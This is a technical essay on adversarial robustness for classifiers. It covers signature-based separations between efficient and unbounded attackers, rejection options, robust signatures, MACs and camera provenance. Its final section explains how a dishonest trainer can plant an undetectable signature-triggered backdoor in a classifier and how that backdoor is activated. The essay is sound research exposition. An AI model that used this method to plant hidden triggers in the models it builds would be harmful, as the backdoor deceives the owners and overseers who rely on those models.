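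A task with many more labels can meet the printed bound even for inaccurate learners, at least if classifiers cannot abstain. Suppose the label, the tag and the output of F_k each have about (log₂ n)² bits. If an attacker overwrites the tag with zeros, the classifier has to guess the whole label. It guesses correctly with probability about 2^(−(log₂ n)²), which is negligible, and the attack still takes only polylogarithmically many changes.

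Some tasks that are hard for classifiers without a rejection option are no longer hard with one. Degwekar and colleagues also describe a task based on a linear code, a set of strings closed under bitwise addition. Class 0 contains the codewords, and class 1 contains the same codewords with every bit flipped. The attacker adds random noise, changing on the order of √n bits. Telling the noisy classes apart would break the assumption that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem in cryptography, is hard, so a classifier that has to answer does no better than chance.

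A learner that may reject inputs can avoid this. Given enough examples, it can recover the entire code by Gaussian elimination. It then labels exact codewords 0 and exact flipped codewords 1, and rejects everything else (⋆). The two classes are so far apart that no attacker within the budget can turn a member of one into a member of the other, so even an unbounded attacker can only cause rejections. This task is therefore not robust-hard in Garg and colleagues' game, and it can't serve as the base problem for their next result.

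### Signing a robust-hard problem

Garg and colleagues apply their construction to a robust-hard base problem in Corollary 9, which is Corollary 7 in the published version. With the correct bound for two labels, it says that every polynomial-time learner L for the signed problem satisfies

AdvRisk_{b+ℓ}(L) ≥ 1/2 − negl(n),

while hₙ still withstands efficient attackers whose budget is proportional to n. Construction 7 keeps the base problem fixed, but robust-hardness is a statement about growing inputs, so here the base problem has to grow along with the key.

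Garg and colleagues say that the corollary follows from Theorem 8 and the definition of robust-hardness. However, Theorem 8 covers only classifiers that check the signature and then apply some h, whereas a learner for the signed problem may return any function of x, σ and the encoded key. A reduction closes this gap by turning a learner L for the signed problem into a learner for the base problem.

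1. Take labelled examples of the base problem, generate a fresh key pair for each, sign them, and run L on the result to obtain a classifier g.
2. To label a base input x, generate another fresh key pair, sign x, and return g(x, σ, [vk]).

Both steps are efficient, so the hardness of the base problem applies to the new learner. On the tagged task, either flipping the tag or doing nothing therefore beats the learner with probability at least 1/2 − negl(n).

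The unbounded attacker can carry out the same attack on g directly. Given a signed input, it flips the tag to get x′ and searches for signing keys that fit vk. It picks one at random, with the probability that honest key generation would have given it, and signs x′ with that key. The result has the same distribution as an honestly signed x′, so g responds exactly as it would in step 2. The attack changes one bit of x and at most ℓ bits of the signature. If leaving the signed input unchanged works better, the attacker does that instead.

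Without signatures, flipping the tag takes almost no computation. Degwekar and colleagues required this because they wanted damaging changes to be easy to find. The signature makes the same one-bit change infeasible for an efficient attacker. An efficient learner can therefore easily find a classifier that resists efficient attackers, namely hₙ with an h that reads the tag. But no efficient learner can find one that also does better than chance against an unbounded attacker.

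A classifier that resists the unbounded attacker exists, and anyone who knows the key k can write it down. It ignores the tag and the signature and decodes the rest of the input. With 512-bit signatures, the attacker needs at most 513 changes to defeat the learned classifiers, but the classifier with the key withstands 513 changes when m is at least 4,104. Corollary 9 therefore does not show that the unbounded attacker defeats every classifier.

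A different base problem extends the result to every efficient classifier, including those that no learner could find. Degwekar and colleagues replace the pseudorandom function with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. They also use a hard-core bit of f, which is a bit hc(u) that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(u) noticeably better than chance. The input is now

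(y, Encode(f(u), hc(u) ⊕ y)).

Producing examples is still easy, because the sampler chooses u first and then computes f(u) and hc(u). But this task has no secret key for recovering the label efficiently once the tag is gone, so the defender would have to invert f. The same argument about flipped tags and fresh signatures then applies to every polynomial-size classifier g for the signed problem. Only a defender with far more computing power could resist the unbounded attacker.

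### A single signed bit

Keeping only the tag is enough to defeat defenders with unlimited computing power as well. Let the base problem be a single fair coin toss x, with x itself as the label. The signed input is (x, σ, [vk]), where σ is a signature and [vk] is an encoded key. The classifier h that returns x is always right, so by Theorem 8 an efficient attacker beats hₙ with only negligible probability at budgets up to er·n.

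The unbounded attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Flip x.
2. Search through all possible runs of key generation for those that produce vk, and draw a signing key sk′ from them with the probability it would have had in an honest run.
3. Sign the flipped bit with sk′ and leave the encoded key alone.

The attack changes at most 1 + ℓ bits, or 513 with Ed25519. The result has exactly the distribution of a natural input of the other class, because the class bit is correct for that class, the signature comes from the honest signing algorithm, and the pair (sk′, vk) is as likely as it would be in honest key generation.

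Now let g be any classifier for this problem, with error δ on natural inputs. Because the two classes are equally common, the attacker's outputs taken together look exactly like a stream of natural inputs, and g gives their apparent label with probability 1 − δ. That label is 1 − x, while the original label was x. Hence

AdvRisk_{1+ℓ}(g) ≥ 1 − δ.

Every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2 against the unbounded attacker. If a classifier g errs on natural inputs with probability δ, the attack makes it err with probability at least 1 − δ, so a classifier with 1 per cent natural error is wrong at least 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who changes nothing succeeds with probability δ, and either δ or 1 − δ is at least 1/2. The bound holds even if g runs for exponential time, has complete information about the task, and can reject any input.

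The attacker has to imitate the honest signer here, which the proof of Theorem 8 didn't require. Any valid signature works against hₙ, because hₙ only runs the verification algorithm. But Ed25519 computes each signature deterministically from the signing key and the message, so a defender with unlimited computing power could list the few signatures that an honest signer might have produced under vk and reject all others. The attacker defeats this check too by sampling a signing key and using it honestly.

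The bound also implies that the true labelling of the signed problem can't be robust at this budget. The true labelling makes no errors on natural inputs, and the inequality rules out low adversarial risk for any such classifier. The attack succeeds because a natural input of the other class lies within the budget, and the changed input contains no information about the original bit.

For any fixed base problem with equally common classes, a large enough budget also lets the unbounded attacker defeat every accurate classifier. The attacker can replace all d bits of x with a random natural example from another class and sign it, which takes at most d + ℓ changes, or 1,512 in the 1,000-bit task. So at budgets from 1,512 to 1,621, every accurate classifier loses to the unbounded attacker, while hₙ still withstands efficient ones. At a budget of 600, a better classifier resisted both efficient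 and unbounded attackers.

For CIFAR-10 pictures the figure is 25,088 changes. A binary Goppa code of about 477,000 bits could protect the key against that many. The attacker would then change only about 5 per cent of the signed input, but this could include the whole picture. As n grows, er·n eventually exceeds d + ℓ. At budgets between d + ℓ and er·n, the strong summary by Gluch and colleagues is correct for balanced classes, provided that "robust" means accurate both on natural inputs and under attack. Theorem 8 doesn't prove this, however.

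All of this depends on the corrupted-input rule, which scores the classifier against the original label. Under the error-region rule, the attack on the signed bit fails because the altered input is a genuine example of the other class, and an accurate classifier labels it correctly. No choice of base problem could restore the claim that the attacker defeats every classifier, because under that rule the true labelling always has an adversarial risk of 0. The corrupted-input rule makes sense if the bit is a message, such as a yes or no from a bank, since the recipient wants to know what the bank sent. It is harder to defend when the attacker has replaced a picture of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog".

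The results about efficient learners and efficient classifiers hold under either rule. If the true label is the one that decoding gives, flipping the tag doesn't change it, so the attack succeeds under both rules or neither.

| What the unbounded attacker defeats | Base problem needed | Scoring rule | Source or deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| hₙ, built on a fragile h | Any problem with an accurate but fragile h | Corrupted-input; also error-region if b changes to x never alter the true label | Theorem 8 of Garg and colleagues |
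| Every classifier from an efficient learner | Tagged task with a pseudorandom function | Either | Corollary 9 of Garg and colleagues, with the bound corrected to 1/2 − negl(n) |
| Every efficient classifier, however found | Tagged task with a one-way permutation | Either | Deduction, using a task from Degwekar and colleagues |
| Every accurate classifier, however powerful | One fair bit, or any fixed problem with equally common classes at budgets of at least d + ℓ | Corrupted-input only | Deduction |

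## Can the classifier always give an answer instead of rejecting?

Every guarantee for hₙ so far depends on the rejection symbol ⋆, because the game doesn't count a refusal to label a tampered input as an error. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some systems can't refuse, such as one that reads traffic signs in real time and has to output a label even when an image looks suspicious. They give a second construction for such systems, but its separation holds only for the classifier they chose, and another classifier for the same task resists both efficient and unbounded attackers.

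### What rejection costs

Flipping any one of the 24,576 picture bits in a signed CIFAR-10 input makes hₙ reject it, because the old signature no longer matches. An attacker who can change only one bit can therefore deny service on practically every input, without knowing anything about h. The unsigned network would very probably still give most of these pictures the same label.

Accidental errors cause the same damage. Suppose a noisy connection flips each bit with probability 1 in 10,000. The picture and its signature total 25,088 bits, so only about 8 per cent of inputs arrive intact, and hₙ rejects the other 92 per cent.

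Signed photographs already have this problem. C2PA, a standard for recording where a picture came from, attaches a signed record called a manifest to the file. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that changing a single bit of the picture detaches the manifest. They add that existing web infrastructure can't readily support manifests, so a picture can lose its manifest even without an attacker.

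One way to account for these drawbacks is to penalize the classifier for rejecting. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) uses a loss that penalizes rejecting a slightly altered input at least as much as rejecting a heavily altered one. The game of Garg and colleagues is an extreme case, with a loss of 1 for rejecting an unchanged input and 0 for rejecting an input with one or more changed bits. If the loss for rejecting after one change were 0.5 instead, a one-bit attacker could raise the average loss of hₙ in the CIFAR-10 example from 0.10 to 0.55. The attacker would leave alone the 10 per cent of pictures that h already gets wrong and flip one bit in each of the others.

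Replacing ⋆ with a label doesn't work. If hₙ answered "cat" whenever the check failed, an attacker could make it label every picture "cat" by flipping one bit, and that label would be wrong for 90 per cent of pictures when the ten classes are equally common. A random label would be wrong equally often. If hₙ returned h(x) instead, the attacker could ignore the signature and use the one-pixel attack as before.

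### Putting the label in the signature

Construction 13 of Garg and colleagues uses the validity of a signature as the label. It starts from any distribution of pairs (x, y) in which the label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

1. Draw (x, y) and generate a fresh key pair (sk, vk).
2. Encode both x and vk with an error-correcting code, giving two strings [x] and [vk] of n bits each.
3. If y is 1, let σ be a genuine signature on x. If y is 0, let σ be a random string of ℓ bits that is not a valid signature on x.
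4. Output [x], then n copies of σ, then [vk], with the label y.

The classifier decodes x and vk and checks every copy of σ. It answers 1 if at least one copy is a valid signature on x, and 0 otherwise, so it never rejects. It makes no mistakes on natural inputs.

According to Theorem 14, this classifier has negligible adversarial risk against efficient attackers with budget er·n, while an unbounded attacker can raise the risk to 1/2 with ℓ changes. Both encodings decode correctly after er·n changes, so an efficient attacker can change the output only by altering the copies of σ. The two labels need separate arguments.

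If the label is 1, even an attacker with unlimited computing power has to invalidate all n copies to change the classifier's answer. Each copy takes at least one change, and the attacker can make at most er·n changes, which is fewer than n, so at least one copy stays valid and the classifier answers 1.

If the label is 0, the attacker needs only one valid signature on x, which would be a forgery. The attacker has never seen a genuine signature under this key, because the copies of σ are random strings. The proof therefore requires less of the signature scheme than Theorem 8, where the attacker starts with one genuine signature.

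An unbounded attacker finds a valid signature by exhaustive search and writes it over the first copy. This takes at most ℓ changes and makes the classifier answer 1 on every input, so its output carries no information. The attacker wins on exactly the inputs with label 0, so the risk is 1/2 at every budget from ℓ to er·n. Garg and colleagues describe decisions at this level of risk as meaningless, since a coin toss does as well.

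The 8,192-bit Goppa code from the earlier example corrects 610 changes, and with Ed25519 signatures the unbounded attacker needs at most 512. The two attackers therefore differ at budgets from 512 to 610. Each input has 8,192 copies of a 512-bit string and is about half a megabyte long. The proof needs only 611 copies to guarantee that one survives 610 changes, which would shorten the input to about 41 kilobytes.

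### A better rule for the same task

The separation depends on accepting any single valid copy, but a defender could instead use a classifier that finds the most common of the n blocks and verifies only that one. An attacker with er·n changes can alter at most er·n blocks. Since er is below one quarter for the codes in question, more than three quarters of the blocks are still identical to the original σ. The most common block is therefore σ, both encodings decode correctly, and the classifier gives the same answer it would have given without an attack.

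So this classifier has zero adversarial risk at budget er·n, even against an unbounded attacker. It is as fast as the original one, since it runs one verification instead of n. It works even if signatures can be forged, because a forged signature in a few blocks has no effect. Theorem 14 is correct for the "any copy" rule, but the task is easy to classify robustly. A harder base problem repaired a similar weakness in Theorem 8, but it can't repair Construction 13, because the most-common-block rule works for every distribution of (x, y).

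Using fewer copies doesn't make the task hard either. With 611 copies and 610 changes, the attacker can alter almost every block, so the most-common-block rule fails. But the defender can take a majority vote separately in each of the 512 bit positions. Reversing one vote takes 306 changes, so the attacker can reverse at most one. The defender then checks the resulting string and the 512 strings that differ from it in one bit, and answers 1 if any of them is a valid signature. If the label is 1, the genuine signature is among the strings checked. If the label is 0, every string checked is within two bits of a random string. About 131,000 strings are that close, and fewer than one 512-bit string in 2²⁵⁰ is a valid Ed25519 signature on a given message, so the defender almost never finds one. This classifier also resists unbounded attackers.

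### Blanking the signature

The one-bit signed task, whose input is a fair bit x with a signature σ and an encoded key [vk], does not separate efficient from unbounded attackers if the classifier must always answer. An unbounded attacker defeats every accurate classifier on this task, and without rejection an efficient attacker can do the same by overwriting the bit and the signature with zeros. This takes at most 1 + ℓ changes, or 513 with Ed25519, and about half that on average. Only the encoded key remains, and it was generated independently of x, so every classifier is wrong exactly half the time, however much computing power it has.

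The attacker has to damage the signature σ as well as the bit, because if only the bit changes, a classifier can test σ against both 0 and 1 and answer with the bit for which σ is valid.

The same attack limits how much signatures can help with any base problem when rejection is not allowed. Suppose that a classifier g for the signed problem always answers and withstands efficient attackers who make k changes. Such an attacker can blank the signature with at most ℓ changes and use the remaining k − ℓ on x, so g must withstand k − ℓ changes to x even when the signature is blank. A defender could therefore classify unsigned inputs by attaching a blank signature and a freshly generated encoded key to each one and running g. The resulting classifier for the base problem withstands efficient attackers who make k − ℓ changes. Without rejection, attaching a signature therefore protects against at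 most ℓ more changes by an efficient attacker.

At a budget of d + ℓ, the efficient attacker can blank x too. The best the classifier can then do is name the most common label, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time if there are ten equally common classes. For large n, the guarantee in Theorem 8 extends to such budgets, but no classifier that always answers could match it.

### From a detector to a slow classifier

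In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves a general theorem that seems at first to contradict this. If computing time doesn't matter, allowing a classifier to reject can at most double the attack distance it tolerates at a given failure rate. Suppose a detector, meaning a classifier that may reject, fails on a fraction β of inputs when the attacker can move them a distance ε, with failures counted much as Garg and colleagues count them. Then some classifier that always answers fails on at most a fraction β at distance ε/2.

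The new classifier first runs the detector on its input. If the detector gives a label, the classifier repeats it. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts and gives that input's label. If there is none, it guesses. The search makes the classifier slow.

To see why it works, suppose that an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to a point z on which the new classifier is wrong. Then the detector either mislabels z, mislabels the accepted input that the search found, or rejects everything within ε/2 of z, including x. The accepted input is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so in all three cases the detector has failed on x. The new classifier therefore can't fail more often than the detector.

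For example, in the 1,000-bit task of all-zero and all-one strings, a detector that rejects all other strings withstands 999 bit changes. Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier that looks for a natural string within 499 changes of the input. This classifier correctly labels every natural input with up to 499 bits changed, without rejecting any of them.

Tramèr uses the theorem to check published defences. The reported results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a slow classifier far more robust than the best known ones. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75 per cent at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies an equally accurate classifier at half that distance, 1.45. The best accuracy at 1.45 was then 30 per cent. Defences with mathematical guarantees fitted the factor of two much better. A certified detector reached 37 per cent at one distance, and a certified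 classifier reached 39 per cent at half of it.

The theorem doesn't help with signed inputs because β counts every attack that exists, even those no one could find. For the signed CIFAR-10 classifier, β is at least 0.68 at budgets of 536 and above. At best, the theorem therefore guarantees a slow classifier that may fail on 68 per cent of pictures, even though efficient attackers almost never fool the detector.

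The argument fails because the slow classifier's exhaustive search can find forged signatures that the attacker could never have found. Suppose that ε is 1,621 and an attacker flips one bit of a signed picture. The detector rejects the result, and the slow classifier searches every string within 810 changes. It may find the original picture, but this region also contains pictures with one altered pixel and a forged signature. These take at most 537 changes to reach, and the detector accepts them with the wrong label.

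Choosing the nearest accepted input would repair a single flipped bit, but it wouldn't help in the one-bit signed task if an attacker blanks the input. Both 0 and 1 have valid signatures under the key, and which signed bit is nearest to the blank string doesn't depend on the original bit.

Tramèr also says that the theorem doesn't carry over to computational hardness results, including those of Garg and colleagues and of Bubeck and colleagues. Tramèr's reason is that a robust detector would imply only a slow robust classifier, which these results don't rule out. That reason concerns the learner's computation, whereas the obstacle for the signed classifier is the limit on the attacker's computation. Gluch and colleagues say the equivalence holds "if computation is disregarded", which covers both cases.

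### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Rejection would be less of a problem if a few changed bits didn't invalidate the signature. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) construct signatures that tolerate such changes. They use them to mark text from language models by hiding in each block of text a signature on the block before it. A robust signature verifies on every message within a set Hamming distance of the signed one, and no efficient attacker can make it verify on a message farther away. A recoverable signature also lets the verifier restore the signed message exactly.

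The main ingredient is a property-preserving hash, a function h that compresses messages but still lets anyone tell from two hashes whether the original messages are close. For Hamming distance, anyone who has h(y) and h(y′) can compute whether y and y′ differ in at most r bits. The answer must be correct even when an efficient attacker chooses the messages after seeing h.

To sign y, the signer computes h(y) and signs it with an ordinary signature scheme, producing τ. The robust signature consists of h(y) and τ. To check it against a message y′, the verifier checks τ, then uses h(y) and h(y′) to test whether y′ is close to y.

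To make this check pass on a distant message, an attacker must either present a pair (h(y), τ) that the signer never issued, which means forging an ordinary signature, or reuse a genuine pair, which means finding a distant message that the hash wrongly marks as close. Both are infeasible for an efficient attacker.

Lin and colleagues prove that if r is less than half the message length, every such hash for Hamming distance also lets the verifier recover y from h(y) and a damaged message y′ within r bits of y.

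1. Flip the bits of y′ one after another, keeping each flip, and test after every flip whether the result is still close to y. Each flip changes the distance by exactly one. After all the bits have been flipped the distance exceeds r, so the test must fail at some point.
2. Go back one flip. The string is now exactly r bits from y.
3. Flip each bit of this string separately. If the string differs from y in that position, the flip reduces the distance to r − 1 and the test succeeds. Otherwise the distance becomes r + 1 and the test fails.

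Step 3 shows exactly where the string differs from y, so the verifier can restore y. The whole procedure takes at most about twice as many tests as the message has bits.

A robust signature is as long as the hash and the ordinary signature combined. If it has to tolerate changes in a constant fraction of the message, its length is a constant fraction of the message's length. For a smaller number of changes r in a message of N bits, the hash takes on the order of r log N bits, plus the output of a collision-resistant hash function (one for which no efficient attacker can find two inputs with the same output). Lin and colleagues' recoverable signatures require only such a function and an ordinary signature scheme that is strongly unforgeable, meaning that attackers can't even produce a new signature on a message that has already been signed.

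Nobody appears to have used these signatures in a separation, but their effect in Construction 7 is easy to work out. Suppose each CIFAR-10 picture carries a recoverable signature that tolerates 24 changed bits. Then r log₂ N is about 350. Adding a 256-bit hash output and a 512-bit ordinary signature gives roughly 1,100 bits, ignoring the constant factor in the first term. If an attacker changes one pixel, the classifier restores the original picture and returns h(x), where hₙ would have rejected the input. Noise in a few bits of the picture would also be harmless. An unbounded attacker can still replace the whole signature with a forged one, so a separation remains possible if the encoded key is long enough.

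Although the vulnerable part of the input has shrunk from 25,088 bits to about 1,100, an attacker can still make verification fail by flipping one bit of the signature string τ. The classifier must then reject or guess.

Hamming distance is also a poor measure of similarity for pictures. Cropping or brightening a photograph changes a large share of its bits but not what it shows. Fairoze and colleagues instead propose signing an embedding, a short numerical summary that a neural network computes from the picture's content. But they found that with current embedding models, an attacker can find clearly different pictures whose embeddings match. A property-preserving hash rules out such matches, but Lin and colleagues concede that the Hamming version is not especially compelling for images.

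### Encoding the label and its signature together

If an error-correcting code protected the signature string as well, even the unbounded attacker couldn't replace the signature within the number of changes the decoder can correct, so neither attacker would gain anything. A separation without rejection therefore requires allowing more changes, enough that the damaged string could have come from more than one original.

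There appears to be no published task on which some classifier that always answers resists efficient attackers, while an unbounded attacker defeats every such classifier. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* defines robustness without rejection, but its hardness results limit the learner rather than the attacker. It only remarks that if damaging changes exist but are computationally hard to find, their existence "is not an issue".

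Such a task can nevertheless be built by adapting the scheme of Micali and colleagues, which signs a message and then encodes the message and signature together. The adaptation and the argument for it are deduced here. The adaptation uses list decoding, which returns every message whose encoding lies within a given distance of a damaged string. Some binary codes can be list-decoded efficiently, with a short list, even when nearly half the bits are damaged. In one such family, which combines Reed–Solomon and Hadamard codes, any two encodings also differ in at most half their positions. The sampler produces an example as follows.

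1. Toss a fair coin to choose the label y, generate a fresh key pair, and sign y to obtain σ.
2. Encode the pair (y, σ) with a code from this family, giving a string c of m bits.
3. Encode vk separately, in a string long enough to survive m/2 changes.
4. Output (c, [vk]) with the label y.

The classifier decodes vk, list-decodes c, and answers with the bit from any bit-signature pair on the list that verifies. If none verifies, it answers 0. The original pair is always on the list if the attacker makes up to just under m/2 changes, so the classifier can be wrong only if the list also contains the opposite bit with a valid signature, which would be a forgery. List decoding is efficient, so an efficient attacker who could cause this error could also find the forgery by running the decoder. Efficient attackers therefore succeed with only negligible probability.

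The unbounded attacker samples a signing key that fits vk, as in the attack on the one-bit signed task, and uses it to sign the opposite bit. Encoding the result gives a string c′ that differs from c in at most m/2 positions. The attacker picks half of these positions at random and changes c to match c′ there, which takes at most m/4 changes. The resulting string is exactly halfway between an honest encoding of 0 and an honest encoding of 1, and has the same distribution whichever bit was the original. Every classifier that must answer is therefore wrong half the time, even with unlimited computing power.

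So budgets from m/4 to just under m/2 separate the two attackers for the whole task, without rejection. This again depends on scoring against the original label. The range is narrow because the all-zero string is an encoding in these codes, so it differs from c in at most m/2 positions. An efficient attacker with a budget of m/2 can therefore set all of c to zero, and so needs at most about twice the budget at which the unbounded one succeeds. In Construction 7, which allows rejection, the ratio between the two budgets grows without limit as n grows.

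The encoded key [vk] must also have more than 2m bits to be recoverable after m/2 changes, because of the one-quarter error limit for binary codes that decode to a single answer. The whole input then has more than 3m bits, so the unbounded attacker changes less than a twelfth of it.

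## Who must hold the keys?

In the signed problem, every example has its own key pair, and the signing key is discarded after one use. Simpler arrangements exist, and camera makers already use something close to one of them. The arrangements differ in who can forge a signature, what information the learner needs besides its examples, and who can produce new examples.

| Where the keys are | Who can sign an altered input | What the learner needs besides examples | Who can produce new examples |
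|---|---|---|---|
| One pair for the whole task, signing key at the data source | The source | The verification key, unless the inputs reveal it | Only the source |
| A fresh pair per example, signing key discarded | No efficient attacker, under the original key | Nothing | Anyone |
| One secret key, shared by the source and the classifier | The source and anyone who reads the classifier | The secret key | Only holders of the key |
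| Signing key with a dishonest trainer | The trainer | Nothing | Anyone, because the data stay as they were |

### One key pair for the whole task

Before presenting their actual construction, Garg and colleagues sketch a version with a single key pair (sk, vk). The data source keeps sk and attaches the signature σ = Sign(sk, x) to every x, so the signed input is (x, σ). The classifier has vk built in, outputs ⋆ if the signature fails, and otherwise returns h(x). A signed CIFAR-10 picture then has 25,088 bits instead of 33,280. The input contains no key that an attacker could overwrite, so the design needs no error-correcting code.

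Garg and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning this version. First, the learner needs vk, but a learner normally receives only examples. If extra information were allowed, the learner could be given a description of a robust classifier and would have nothing left to learn. Second, nobody can sample the distribution without sk.

The first problem is easier to solve than they suggest. They write that constructing the classifier without knowing vk is computationally hard, but this depends on the signature scheme. With ECDSA, another widely used scheme, anyone can compute a few candidate verification keys from one signed message, and a second signed message usually settles which is right. More generally, the source can append vk to every signature, which doesn't help a forger because vk is public anyway. The learner copies vk from its training examples, builds it into the classifier, and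 ignores the key in any test input, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it.

The lack of public sampling is more serious, and a permanent signing key also conflicts with the definition of computational robustness. That definition uses the highest success rate of any polynomial-size circuit on a fixed distribution. If the distribution depends on one fixed signing key, some of those circuits have the key built in, which adds a few hundred bits to their size and lets them sign any altered picture. Such circuits exist even if nobody knows how to find them, so the adversarial risk against efficient attackers is high wherever adversarial examples for h are easy to find. The guarantee would have to be an average over random keys, with the attacker fixed before the key is generated. The robust-hard task with a pseudorandom function needed a similar average.

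An attacker can also reuse genuine signatures. The attacker in the game may draw further examples, and with a permanent key the classifier accepts the signatures on all of them. If one of these examples has a different label from x and lies within the budget, the attacker can submit it and win without forging anything. The informal argument for the single-key version doesn't cover this case, because it treats every validly signed x′ other than x as a forgery.

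This hardly matters for photographs at a budget of 536 bits, because two pictures of different things rarely differ in only a few hundred of their 24,576 bits. For the one-bit signed task, however, it removes the separation between efficient and unbounded attackers. Ed25519 signatures are deterministic, so with a permanent key the whole task has only two inputs, a signed 0 and a signed 1. An efficient attacker sees both after a few draws and can turn one into the other by changing at most 513 bits.

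A serial number would prevent this replay attack. The source would draw a random 256-bit string r for each example, sign x and r together, and attach r encoded with an error-correcting code. If the attacker's changes stay within the code's error limit, the classifier still decodes the original serial number. A signature copied from another genuine example then fails to verify, because that example has a different serial number. In Construction 7, the encoded verification key also serves as the serial number. A serial number doesn't solve the sampling problem, however, and anyone who steals or computes the single signing key can still sign anything.

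Cameras that sign their photographs come closest to this arrangement, with the manufacturer's devices as the data source. They mostly use C2PA's *Content Credentials* standard, which checks that the claims belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with, but not whether the recorded history is "good" or "bad". According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's cameras sign at the moment of capture, though as of December 2026 only for still images. Apple (2026) criticises systems that sign after software has processed the picture, since false pixel data may have entered by then. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the sensor itself signs the pixels. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows that the concern is justified, with an AI-generated image that has a valid camera signature even though the key never left the phone's secure chip.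 Even a signature made as intended protects only against later changes. If somebody puts a misleading sticker on a stop sign, the camera signs a faithful picture of the sticker. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports a similar objection from developers to Apple's system, that a user can photograph a screen. Sony has a separate check for three-dimensional subjects to catch this. A camera signature is evidence of where a picture came from, but a classifier can still mislabel the picture.

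### A fresh pair for every example

Generating a new key pair for each example solves all of these problems. The learner needs no side information, and anyone can sample the data by running key generation. No attacking circuit can have the right signing key built in, because the challenger generates the key after the circuit is fixed. Genuine signatures from other examples don't help the attacker, since they belong to other keys.

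When each input gets a fresh key pair, the verification key vk has to be sent as part of the input. An attacker could overwrite a bare key, so Construction 7 encodes vk with an error-correcting code, and the guarantee holds only while the code can recover it. An efficient attacker who may change every bit can replace vk with a new key and sign anything under it. If a permanent key were built into the classifier, the same attacker could submit only inputs that the source has signed.

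Somebody also has to delete the signing keys. In the game, the challenger does this before the attacker receives the input. In practice, the signing would have to happen where the attacker can't reach it. A signer who secretly kept the keys could alter any of the inputs later, so the signer must be trustworthy even when sampling is public.

### A secret key inside the classifier

A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job to a signature, but uses the same secret key to produce a short tag for a message and to check it. The data source could send (x, t), where t is the tag on x, and the classifier could recompute the tag and output ⋆ if it doesn't match t.

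With a MAC, the same key creates and checks tags, so anyone who can read the classifier can forge them. An efficient attacker can extract the key, change one pixel of a picture, and compute the new tag. This attack succeeds as often as the one-pixel search does against the unprotected network, so the separation between efficient and unbounded attackers disappears. A classifier that checks digital signatures avoids this problem because it holds no secret to extract.

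If the classifier stays secret, the separation can vanish because some MACs are secure even against attackers with unlimited computing power. These MACs go back to Wegman and Carter, and a simple one works as follows for a CIFAR-10 picture.

1. Split the picture's 24,576 bits into 192 blocks of 128 bits, m₁ to m₁₉₂. Treat each block as an element of a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements, so that blocks can be added and multiplied.
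2. Choose two random field elements r and s as the secret key.
3. Compute the tag t = s + m₁r + m₂r² + … + m₁₉₂r¹⁹².

Suppose an attacker has seen one picture with its tag t and wants a tag t′ for a different picture with blocks m′₁ to m′₁₉₂. Subtracting the two equations removes s, so the forged tag is valid only if

t′ − t = (m′₁ − m₁)r + … + (m′₁₉₂ − m₁₉₂)r¹⁹².

This is a polynomial equation in r of degree at most 192, so at most 192 values of r satisfy it. The attacker learns nothing about r from the tag t, because the random s hides it. The forgery therefore works with probability at most 192/2¹²⁸, which is less than 2⁻¹²⁰. This bound holds however much computing power the attacker has. Even an attacker who submits a billion forgeries to the classifier, and sees each time whether it outputs ⋆, succeeds with probability below 2⁻⁹⁰.

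Valid tags still exist, one for every altered picture, and AdvRisk_b(h) includes them because it doesn't limit queries. An attacker with unlimited queries could try all 2¹²⁸ tags, but an attacker limited to a billion queries can't, even with unlimited computing power.

The code also limits how many tagged examples the attacker may see. If two pictures share both r and s, subtracting their tags gives an equation for r with at most 192 solutions, which even an efficient attacker can easily find. The source can avoid this by numbering the pictures and using a new s for each, but then the classifier must store every s, which takes 16 megabytes for a million pictures.

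Generating the values of s pseudorandomly from a short key would remove the need to store them. It would also restore a separation between efficient and unbounded attackers, because an unbounded attacker who sees enough tagged examples can find the key by trying every possible one, and an efficient attacker can't. However, this argument requires that nobody can inspect the classifier, a condition the signature construction doesn't need.

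### The signing key in the attacker's hands

A dishonest trainer can use the same tools against the classifier's owner. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well on every test the bank runs. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell these alterations to applicants.

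Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a classifier h̃ and outputs a secret key. Activate takes any input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ to which h̃ gives the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only query the classifier, while white-box undetectability also covers those who can read its complete description, including every weight of a neural network.

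The signature version turns any two-label classifier h into a backdoored one. Let n now be the length of a signature in bits, and divide the input into three parts: a signature-sized field σ, one further bit y, and the rest, w. The trainer generates a key pair, keeps sk as the backdoor key, and builds vk into the classifier

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

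The labels are +1 and −1, so the bit y selects the output. To activate the backdoor, the trainer sets y to the desired value, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the field σ. This changes at most n + 1 coordinates, or 513 bits with Ed25519. If these are the lowest-order bits of colour values in a photograph, nobody will see the difference.

On ordinary inputs, the data in the field σ is almost never a valid signature. To find an input on which h̃ and h differ, a tester without sk has to forge one, so no efficient tester with query access can detect the backdoor. Even someone who reads the code of h̃ can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but they may notice the verification routine, so the construction is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

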